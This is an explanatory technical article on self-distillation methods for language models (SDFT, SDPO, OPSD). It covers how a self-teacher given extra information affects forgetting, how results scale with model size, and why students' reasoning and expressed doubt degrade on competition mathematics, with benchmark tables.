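| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

With SDFT, the model learned each task better than with fine-tuning and, on average, kept nearly all of its other abilities. Its score for following precise instructions dropped more than the average after the chemistry training, from 74.3% to 66.8%, though fine-tuning lowered it to 35.3%. In another experiment, one model learned the three tasks in sequence. It kept the earlier skills with SDFT, but with fine-tuning it lost much of each one when the next task began.

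Part of the explanation is that the self-teacher requires a smaller change to the model. On the tool-use task, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for the fine-tuned model. A demonstration written by someone else may use unfamiliar wording, and fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all of it. The self-teacher rephrases the demonstration's content in a style closer to the model's own.

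Results also depend on whether the student or the self-teacher writes the training text. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the student on answers written by the same self-teacher, it did better than with ordinary fine-tuning but worse than with SDFT. Similarly, in Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiment, a student trained on the self-teacher's successful programs reached 42.7%, compared with 48.8% for SDPO.

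A student trained on its own text can still lose old behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models SDFT as a mixture of old and new behaviour, in which the demonstration affects how much probability the teacher assigns to each. If the demonstration made the teacher assign no probability to the old behaviour, a student that matched the teacher perfectly would lose that behaviour too.

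SDFT can also teach a model new facts. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The model trained with SDFT answered 89% of questions about the disasters fully correctly, compared with 80% for a model fine-tuned on the same questions and answers. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. The self-teacher needed both the article and the answer in its prompt, but with the article alone the student reached only 75%.

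SDFT takes about four times as long as fine-tuning because the student has to write answers during training. It can also pass on traces of the teacher's prompt. Some students began their answers with "Based on the text..." although they had been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly solved this. SDFT also had trouble with larger changes in behaviour, such as teaching a model to write out its reasoning when it didn't already do so.

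### Why model size matters

A self-teacher's only advantage over the student is the extra information. If a model can't connect the feedback "Don't include n" with the "+ 1" in its program, its probabilities will be about the same with and without the feedback, and the student will have little to learn. Larger models are generally better at using information in their prompts, so we expect them to be better self-teachers.

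Two of the methods fit this expectation. With a 3-billion-parameter model, SDFT did worse than fine-tuning on the chemistry questions, but it did 4 points better with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion. SDPO did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. With Qwen3, its lead over GRPO was small for the smallest models and larger for the bigger ones. Combining the two signals, with a weight of 0.9 on GRPO and 0.1 on SDPO, helped the weakest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the stronger ones.

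In OPSD, by contrast, the smallest model gained the most, improving by 5.4 points at the final checkpoint, compared with 0.2 for the middle model and 1.6 for the largest. The training signal depends on how much seeing the solution changes what the model would write, and that change need not be greater in larger models. A small model can improve a lot from a solution that it can follow but couldn't have produced, while a larger model may already be able to apply the method. Zhao, Xie and colleagues note that if a problem is so hard that the model can't follow even the solution, the self-teacher can't provide useful guidance.

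### What still comes from outside

None of the three methods needs an external teacher during training, but two used material that stronger models had written. According to Zhao, Xie and colleagues, a more powerful language model wrote the reasoning in OPSD's solutions. For SDFT's chemistry task, GPT-4o wrote up to eight answers to each question, and Shenfeld and colleagues kept one that matched the answer key. GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers about natural disasters. A developer could use demonstrations written by people instead, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

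SDPO depends less on other models because the student generates the successful attempts itself, and the outside information comes from the questions, tests and error messages. The tests still have to be good, since misleading feedback would also mislead the self-teacher.

Sometimes the self-teacher only needs easier access to information the student already has. Song and Zheng describe a later method, OPSDL, in which the student answers a question from a long document while the self-teacher sees only the relevant passages. The student got better at working with long documents but slightly worse at some shorter tasks. In COPSD, another method they describe, the self-teacher has the problem and its solution in English while the student reasons in a language with less training data.

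A gain doesn't prove that the student learned the content of the extra information. One method in Song and Zheng's survey gives the self-teacher a rubric, a list of what a good answer to the question should contain. The student also improved when the rubrics were generic, and even when they were randomly shuffled among the questions.

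## When a teacher that sees the solution makes the student worse

After the first reports on OPSD, SDPO and SDFT, other groups tried self-teachers on more models and problems, and many of their students got worse. Performance fell most clearly in competition mathematics, among models that reason at length before answering. Those students also wrote less and expressed less doubt.

### Shorter answers and fewer doubts

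In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) first examined the teacher's writing. They took 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between an eighth and half of the time, and had the model answer them with different kinds of help in its prompt. They then counted how often ten words that usually signal uncertainty, such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps", appeared in its answers.

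| In the prompt, besides the problem | Right answers | Average length, tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The solution's final write-up | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution, with the reasoning behind it | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

The model used fewer than 5 of these words per thousand tokens when given the full solution, compared with 14 without help, so shorter answers don't fully explain the drop.

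Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its unguided responses, and separately on 800 responses written with the full solution in view. All the responses were correct. The table gives the resulting models' accuracy in percent.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Unguided responses | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
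| Responses guided by the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Letting the student write the text didn't prevent the damage. After SDPO training on about 14,000 mathematics problems, the same model lost about 40% of its accuracy on AIME 2024. Qwen3-1.7B lost 46% and Qwen3-8B lost 12%, both with thinking switched on. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's score from 54.7% to 56.0%.

For example, one AIME problem asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three read downwards add up to 99. The model trained with SDPO worked out that the digits in each column add up to 9 and those in the top row to 8. It then multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000, ignoring the condition on the top row. The model trained with GRPO kept rechecking its work and found the right answer, 45.

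The drop in expressed doubt might accompany the drop in accuracy without causing it. To test this, Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with ordinary correctness rewards, but gave each of the ten words a negative value wherever it appeared, even in a correct answer. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than with SDPO, so discouraging the words is enough to lower accuracy. But the penalty reduced both the words and the extra reasoning that follows them, and the reasoning may matter more.

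### The same teacher with and without the solution

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five thinking models with a version of OPSD. The table shows the models' average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 |
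| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 |

They trained each model three times, and all 15 runs ended below the starting score. Only the OLMo model's drop in score is small enough to be due to chance.

The most informative experiment used an external teacher. Qwen3-8B taught Qwen3-1.7B by scoring the student's responses, and the student's average rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same teacher also had the solution in its prompt, the student's average fell to 35.0% instead. The 2-point gain is borderline and could be due to chance, but the 4.2-point difference between the two students is clear. Only the teacher's prompt changed, so neither the training method nor the 4,096-token limit on training responses can explain the difference.

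The harm depended on how long the models could write. When the test cut answers off at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the self-taught models matched or beat their starting models, probably because more of their answers finished in time. At 32,000 tokens and above, they only matched their starting models or fell behind. Thinking models normally gain most from a long limit, but the self-taught models lost much of that gain. With the longest limit, the average response shrank from 19,395 tokens to 15,391.

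### Forks and the word "wait"

In their study of unchecked code, Zhang and colleagues distinguished forks, where several continuations are reasonable, from locks, where only one is. Kaur and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning, calling a position a fork if the teacher gave its most probable token less than 25% probability and a lock if it gave that token more than 65%. For Qwen3-4B with thinking on, putting a full solution in the teacher's prompt reduced the median share of forks from about 8.3% to 3.5% and raised the share of locks from about 69% to 77%. For an instruction-tuned model, which answers without a long thinking phase, the shares hardly changed.

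At many forks, the student either continues or reconsiders. Kaur and colleagues scored the same student responses with and without answer information in the teacher's prompt. They measured the training signal for each token as the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's, which is negative when the teacher discourages the token. When the student wrote "But wait" in a response that was heading for a wrong answer, the informed teacher gave the two words signals of −1.96 and −4.97. The teacher's probability for "wait" was therefore about 144 times lower than the student's. In another response, one "but" got −12.70, a factor of about 330,000, although the response reached the right answer. The teacher without the solution generally supported such words.

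These are selected examples, but the students' writing after training is consistent with them. Qwen3-1.7B used "wait" 3.85 times per thousand tokens before training, 3.79 times after learning from the ordinary larger teacher, and 2.54 times after learning from the teacher that saw the solution.

Kaur and colleagues don't claim to have shown that losing forks in the reasoning causes the drop in accuracy. One of their controls also suggests that words like "wait" are only a rough guide to where the forks are. Training with the ordinary teacher on only those words helped about as much as training on the same number of random tokens, perhaps because reasoning also branches at ordinary words and symbols.

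### Why OPSD's original results looked better

Zhao, Xie and colleagues had reported gains from OPSD with some of the same models, on the same three competitions. Their settings were different.

| | Original OPSD test | Kaur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking in the student's training responses | Off | On |
| Limit on training responses | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Training problems | 3,200 (100 steps of 32) | 15,000 |
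| Divergence | Forward KL with a cap | Jensen–Shannon |
| Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy | 37.1 → 42.5 | 37.2 → 30.8 |

Kaur and colleagues tested the first difference separately with Qwen3-4B, keeping thinking on in the final test. The model's score fell from 0.591 to 0.532 when its training responses included thinking, but barely changed when they didn't, ending at 0.590.

Kim and colleagues point out another feature of OPSD that may have produced the gain. The teacher had thinking switched on while the student had it switched off, so the teacher had an advantage even without the solution. To separate the two advantages, Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, kept these modes and trained one set of students with the solution in the teacher's prompt and another without it.

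Tested with thinking off after 100 steps, the students whose teacher had *not* seen the solution did better by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion, though the smallest difference could be chance. With thinking on, the differences were small and mixed. When teacher and student both had thinking on, as in Kaur and colleagues' main experiment, OPSD lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 3.6 points, even with the original cap on the loss. Qiu and Agarwal conclude that the large gains come from distilling a model's thinking mode into its non-thinking mode. They call this "reasoning arbitrage".

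This doesn't fully explain why Qwen3-1.7B gained 5.4 points in the original test, where its starting score suggests thinking was on. Kim and colleagues repeated that setup and saw an early gain that faded with more training, so stopping after 100 steps may have helped.

The cap can also change what the student learns. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge*, derive its effect. With the forward KL, an uncapped loss changes the student's score for a token v in proportion to q(v) − p(v), where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. With a cap, a token whose term exceeds the limit no longer pulls on the student, and the change becomes

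q(v) × [1 if v is under the cap, otherwise 0] − Q × p(v)

where Q is the teacher's total probability for all tokens under the cap. Suppose the student gives "wait" 0.3 and "so" 0.7, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Without a cap, the score for "wait" changes by −0.2. The term for "so" is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.7), or 0.23. If the cap is 0.05, this term drops out, Q is 0.1, and the score for "wait" changes by 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.3, or +0.07. The cap has reversed the lesson, and the student becomes *more* likely to write "wait".

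He and colleagues tested this with thinking off for both teacher and student. Without a cap, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 14.8% to about 9.4%. With an extremely low cap, Qwen3-8B rose from 26.3% to 49.6%, while its probabilities moved away from the teacher's and its responses more than doubled in length. The researchers then trained students to move away from the teacher, using a target proportional to p²/q or a weaker version of it. Qwen3-8B reached 73.8%, and it still reached 71.5% when the teacher's prompt contained solutions to unrelated problems.

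Those students can't have learned the solutions. In Kaur and colleagues' tests, the untrained model already scored 75.8% on the same competition with thinking on, so training probably switched on behaviour it already had. The low cap was 0.0000001, whereas Qiu and Agarwal used 0.05 in their copy of OPSD. A cap of 0.05 reverses only the larger disagreements, so it's hard to say how much this effect contributed to the original results.

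A simpler explanation for SDPO's coding gains is that Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained on half of those problems and tested on the other half. On the unseen half, GRPO raised three models' scores by 3.7, 4.9 and 2.6 points, while SDPO lowered their scores by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9. SDPO still gained about 20 points on the problems used for training.

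### Confidence the student can't share

A teacher that sees the solution can be confident because of information the student won't have. Suppose two methods look equally promising, and each works on half of the problems. A student tries one of them. When it fails, the student detects the failure 80% of the time and then succeeds with the other method, so it solves 90% of the problems overall. A teacher with the solution picks the right method every time and never needs to switch. If the student learns to commit to one method as the teacher does, it still has to guess which one but no longer switches after a failure, so it solves only 50%.

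On-policy training should in principle avoid this, because the teacher sees the student's wrong starts and could assign a high probability to "wait" at those points. In practice it often doesn't. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, gave Qwen3-8B the correct solution and had it score wrong answers to AIME problems. It assigned an average probability of 94.5% to stopping at the end of a wrong answer, but only 22.0% to words of reflection such as "Wait" where the student had written them.

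The teacher does use the solution when it continues the work itself. In Qiu and Agarwal's tests, Qwen3-8B took over from a student just after a mistake and reached a valid solution 88.5% of the time with the solution in view, and 63.0% without it. But when asked whether the work so far was correct, models with the solution in view recognised only 13% to 26% of the faulty passages. They could apparently use the solution to solve the problem again without identifying the student's mistake.

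Adhinarta and colleagues compare the self-teacher with an ideal teacher, which is a softer version of the exact filter from the arithmetic example. The ideal teacher makes every right response more probable by the same factor but leaves some probability on the wrong ones. They prove that a small step towards this teacher changes the weights in the same direction as a step that directly raises the chance of a right answer. They then measure the update directions on problems outside the training set. For the Qwen3 models, updates from OPSD and SDPO are less aligned with the ideal direction than GRPO's, and often point away from it.

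### Showing the teacher less

Giving the teacher less information reduced the damage to the student, but in one study it also reduced the benefit. Kim and colleagues removed the reasoning from the solution and kept the final write-up, and Kaur and colleagues gave the teacher only the final answer. Both kept the rest of the training the same, so these comparisons isolate the amount of information. Kim and colleagues' students lost less accuracy but still ended below their starting models. Kaur and colleagues' students also lost less accuracy, but they gained less under short limits.

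Asking the teacher to express more doubt didn't solve the problem either. With such an instruction, the model in Kim and colleagues' first experiment wrote 31 uncertainty words per answer instead of 9, far fewer than the 182 it wrote without the solution. Its student's accuracy still fell substantially.

The kind of information may matter as much as the amount. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) points out that a single complete solution determines the target at every position, although a problem may have several good solutions. According to Qiu and Agarwal, *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) found that full solutions do not necessarily work better than more abstract versions. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) proposes giving the teacher a critique as its extra information. Kaur and colleagues also mention that the coding company Cursor put only a short hint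 in the teacher's prompt for its model Composer 2.5.

*Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) chooses a teacher separately for each token. The candidates are copies of the model that are given different parts of the solution, such as the first half, the last three quarters, or all of it. For each token the student has written, some candidates would raise its probability and others would lower it. The method takes the candidates on the majority side and picks the one whose probabilities differ most from the student's. Qwen3 models trained this way gained up to 5.9 points on average over their starting scores.

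To justify the idea, Luo and colleagues let each candidate teacher write a short passage in the middle of a student's response, and then had the student finish it. The candidate that helped most at one point in a response was also the best at another point only about half the time. They conclude that different tokens need different teachers. But they tested each combination of candidate and point with only four completed responses, so a candidate could easily score best by luck, and the measurements would often disagree even if the best teacher never changed.

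### Changing the target or the teacher

Purified OPSD, a method by Shen and colleagues, keeps the full solution but corrects the teacher's probabilities. It runs the frozen model over the student's text three times, each with a different prompt. It then discounts whatever the solution alone makes likely, and keeps the target close to what the model predicts from the problem alone.

Qiu and Agarwal give the best evidence for this remedy. They trained OLMo-3-7B-Think with the same loss and changed only the target. Accuracy fell from 55.8% to 52.4% with the ordinary target and rose to 58.5% with the purified one, which did better in all three runs. In their mathematics tests of the method, thinking was on for both teacher and student, so without the solution the teacher would have started out identical to the student and taught it nothing. The gain must therefore come from the text added to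 the prompt rather than from reasoning arbitrage, although only a run with unrelated solutions could show that the content of that text matters. Gains on the Qwen3 models were smaller, between 0.7 and 1.9 points.

Another remedy is to let a reward for correct answers determine the direction of each update. In self-distilled RLVR, the self-teacher influences only the size of the update, so a "wait" in a correct response can't receive a negative signal just because the teacher gives it a low probability. SRPO, as summarised in *PSD* (2026), trains on each response with either GRPO or SDPO, depending on whether the response is correct. This should limit the damage, but there is less evidence for it than for Purified OPSD. Hübotter and colleagues' mixture of GRPO and SDPO had given uneven results.

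Yin and colleagues instead replace the teacher with the latest student after every update, while keeping the solution in the teacher's prompt. They call this dynamic co-evolution. The prompt presents the solution as if the model had already written it, then asks the model to solve the problem in its own way. As the student begins to check its work more often, the teacher does too. The probability that the teacher gave to words of reflection rose from 32.8% to 77.4% by the end of training. To keep responses from growing too long, the model also rewrites them and trains on the rewrites that are shorter and still correct.

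With both parts, Qwen3-8B averaged 66.0% on four mathematics competitions, 35.6 points above OPSD. Without the short rewrites, the lead was 35.4 points, so the rewrites saved tokens but added almost no accuracy. The method differs from OPSD in both the prompt and the teacher's updates, so comparisons with a frozen teacher and with slower updates are more useful. Updating the teacher after every round did better than either. Yin and colleagues also compared models at equal length limits and concluded that longer answers alone don't explain the gain.

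This success is surprising, because Kim and colleagues found that even a slowly changing teacher did more harm than a frozen one, and SDPO broke down when the current student taught itself. The models' starting points may explain the difference. Kim and colleagues' model already expressed a lot of doubt, and its updated teachers became steadily more confident. Yin and colleagues turned thinking off for both teacher and student, so their model began with short answers and had room to become more reflective. A teacher that changes with its student may amplify whichever trend has started. In Kaur and colleagues' tests, which used a slightly different set of competitions, Qwen3-8B averaged 63.5% with thinking on, so much of the 35.6 points may again be ability that the model shows in that mode.

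### Where the method still works

Self-teachers do best when the problems a model will face resemble those it trained on. Kim and colleagues varied the number of mathematics problems in the training set. With up to 128 problems, SDPO learned them quickly and made the answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, it began to fall behind GRPO on the training problems. SDPO hurt performance on new problems most when the training set was smallest.

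SDPO's strong results in chemistry fit this pattern, since that dataset contains only six main types of question. Adhinarta and colleagues confirmed the advantage on Qwen3-8B, where SDPO scored 77.7% and GRPO 68.9%. But training on chemistry with SDPO lowered the model's average score across three other sciences and tool use by 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised it by 1.6. A developer who needs a model for one narrow, repetitive task might accept that loss.

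The method is also safer for models without a long thinking phase. In one of Kaur and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B-Instruct first learned to revise its own answers, which raised its average from 44.0% to 55.3%, and OPSD then added another 2.6 points. The thinking version of Qwen3-4B gained 1.1 points from the revision training, but OPSD then lowered its average by 3.3 points. The results at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens suggest that a thinking model may still benefit if its answers have to be short.

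Kaur and colleagues did not test continual learning, the main purpose of SDFT. A student can store a fact about a recent earthquake from its training material and use it later without the document, whereas a worked solution to one competition problem rarely helps much with the next.
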